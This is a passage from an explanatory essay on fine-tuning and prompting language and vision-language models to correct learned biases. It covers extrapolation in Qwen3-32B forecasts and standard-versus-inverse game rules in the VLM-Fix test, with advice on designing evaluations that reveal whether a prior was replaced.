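Fine-tuning that targets one bias can change it a great deal. Gao and colleagues did this for extrapolation, the tendency to expect recent trends to continue. They suspect that Qwen3-32B learned this tendency from financial journalism and investment forums, and that human feedback may have reinforced it, but they tested neither idea.

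In their controlled experiment, a program generated series of numbers with the rule

new value = ρ × last value + random shock

The persistence, ρ, ranged from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.2 and the last value was 50, the best forecast is 10. If ρ is 0, it is always 0. Qwen3-32B saw 40 past values and forecast the next two, then saw one more value and forecast again. Each value therefore had an earlier and a later forecast, and Gao and colleagues fitted

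actual value − later forecast = a + b × (later forecast − earlier forecast)

A forecaster who revises by the right amount has a b of 0. A b of −0.456 means that for every 10 points the model raised its forecast, the new forecast was about 4.6 points too high.

They also asked the model to forecast next month's return for companies in the S&P 500 share index, given the last twelve monthly returns without names or dates. The weight on last month's return shows how far the model extrapolated from it.

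| Qwen3-32B | b at ρ = 0 | b at ρ = 1 | Weight on last month's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.456 | −0.260 | 0.394 |
| Told to act as a rational investor | −0.472 | −0.255 | 0.430 |
| Warned against extrapolation | −0.438 | −0.150 | 0.234 |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA | −0.073 | −0.027 | −0.120 |
| Correct or actual value | 0 | 0 | −0.048 |

Telling the model it was a sophisticated rational investor did not help. A paragraph that described the bias and told the model to avoid it helped somewhat, which suggests an instruction works better when it names the specific mistake. For the number series, LoRA training on about 30,000 examples with the best possible forecasts left no statistically significant overreaction. All six estimates of b were still slightly negative, so a little overreaction may remain.

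However, b does not capture every kind of error. When ρ is 0, every forecast should be 0. The trained model's forecasts for the next value averaged 0.2, which is very good, but its forecasts two steps ahead averaged 6.0, compared with 3.0 before training. These two-step forecasts varied much less than before and were closer to 0 overall, but they were more biased in one direction.

The stock forecasts overshot as well. After a month in which a share rose by 10%, the untrained model added 3.9 percentage points to its forecast for the next month, and the trained model subtracted 1.2. In the test period, from 2016 to 2024, actual returns fell by only about 0.5 points after such a month, a drop barely distinguishable from zero. The model was trained on returns from 2001 to 2011, and may have learned a reversal that was stronger in those years or exaggerated a weak one.

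The untrained model's average forecast had been correct, but after training it also rose to 2.9% a month, while actual returns averaged 1.1%. Compounded over a year, those are gains of 41% and 14%. Training did improve how the model ranked shares. Those with higher forecasts now tended to do slightly better than others, whereas before they had done slightly worse. But the forecasts explained only about 0.1% of the variation in returns.

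Gao and colleagues describe the bias as corrected, which is mostly fair for the number series. For shares, the model went from expecting trends to continue to expecting too strong a reversal, and it also became too optimistic.

### Learning one rule and losing its opposite

*Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) gives a cleaner demonstration with VLM-Fix, a test built from finished boards of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), Reversi, Connect Four and Dots and Boxes. Each prompt contains either the standard rule, such as "three in a row wins", or its inverse, "three in a row loses", and a question about who won or lost. The boards are the same under both rules, and with two players a guess is right half the time.

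Fourteen vision-language models averaged 67.1% under the standard rules and 52.5% under the inverse ones. They could read the boards about equally well under both, averaging 71.0% and 68.8% when Alam asked directly about the board, for instance who had three in a row.

Changing the vocabulary worked better than many warnings have. When the made-up words "KAP" and "POM" replaced "winner" and "loser", accuracy under the inverse rules rose to 63.1%, close to the 65.4% under the standard rules. Accuracy fell back to 53.5% when the prompt explained that KAP meant the favourable outcome. The idea of winning, even without the word, seems to lead the model to apply the standard rule.

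A similar method helped with the altered pictures from VLMBias. Alam turned them upside down and asked models to count visible legs as "items", without using the word "animal". Accuracy on animals rose from 3.6% to 22.2%. Part of the gain may come from the word "visible", which makes it clearer that the question is about the picture.

Written reasoning also raised the averages, to 85.0% and 74.1%. With it, GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, scored over 99% under both rules, so this particular prior can already be too weak to change a capable model's answers.

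Alam then trained two small Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 8,192 examples. Models trained only on the standard rules improved on new boards under those rules but did worse under the inverse rules than they had before training. Models trained only on the inverse rules showed the opposite pattern. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, also made the models worse under the rules they weren't trained on, but less so than training on example answers did.

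The likely reason is that a model doesn't need to read a rule that never changes. If every training example has the inverse rule, the model can answer every example correctly by naming the player who would normally have lost. Training then replaces the old prior with a new one, and the model follows the prompt no better than before.

Training on both rules removes that shortcut, because the right answer for the same board then depends on which rule the prompt gives. Models that learned both rules on noughts and crosses and Reversi also improved under both rules on Connect Four and Dots and Boxes, which were not in their training. This is the best evidence here that training can teach a model to use the prompt instead of a fixed answer. It also shows that a model can learn a good deal from a single pass through about 8,000 examples, which weakens the argument that Llama 3's training was too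 light to teach it anything.

In another experiment, the same two models learned to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. On the altered animals in VLMBias, their accuracy rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, depending on the model and the type of training. On ordinary animals it stayed close to 100%, so they had not simply learned to report an unusual number. The benefit was smaller and less consistent for flags, logos and game boards, so the training had taught them little about checking pictures in general.

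### How to test for a replaced prior

Many tests of a correction contain only cases where the usual answer is wrong. A model that answered "five" for every dog would score 100% on pictures of five-legged dogs. Pictures of ordinary dogs would reveal the error, and pictures of three-legged dogs would show whether a model that gets both ordinary and five-legged dogs right is counting or just choosing between four and five. Tests of an instruction to distrust the prior likewise need questions whose familiar answer is correct, mixed in with no cue to which kind each question is.

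The training mixture also determines which prior is appropriate. If nine tenths of the training pictures show altered animals, a prior that favors alterations works well for that collection but badly for everyday photographs. Researchers therefore need to report results for ordinary and altered cases separately, since an average depends on how many of each they include.

Accuracy alone may not reveal a new preference if the test evidence is strong. Measuring the prior again after training, with the picture or list of letters withheld, would show whether the old preference had weakened, stayed the same or been replaced by another. Error rates on blurred pictures or very long lists would then show whether the prior still affects answers when the evidence is poor.

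A last check should cover tasks outside the training set where the old prior was useful. For example, training on ciphers with rare answers might make a model copy typing errors that its old preference for real words would have corrected. Gao and colleagues expect LoRA to preserve a model's other abilities because the original weights stay fixed, but they report no test of this. The added matrices are active for every prompt, including those unrelated to the training.
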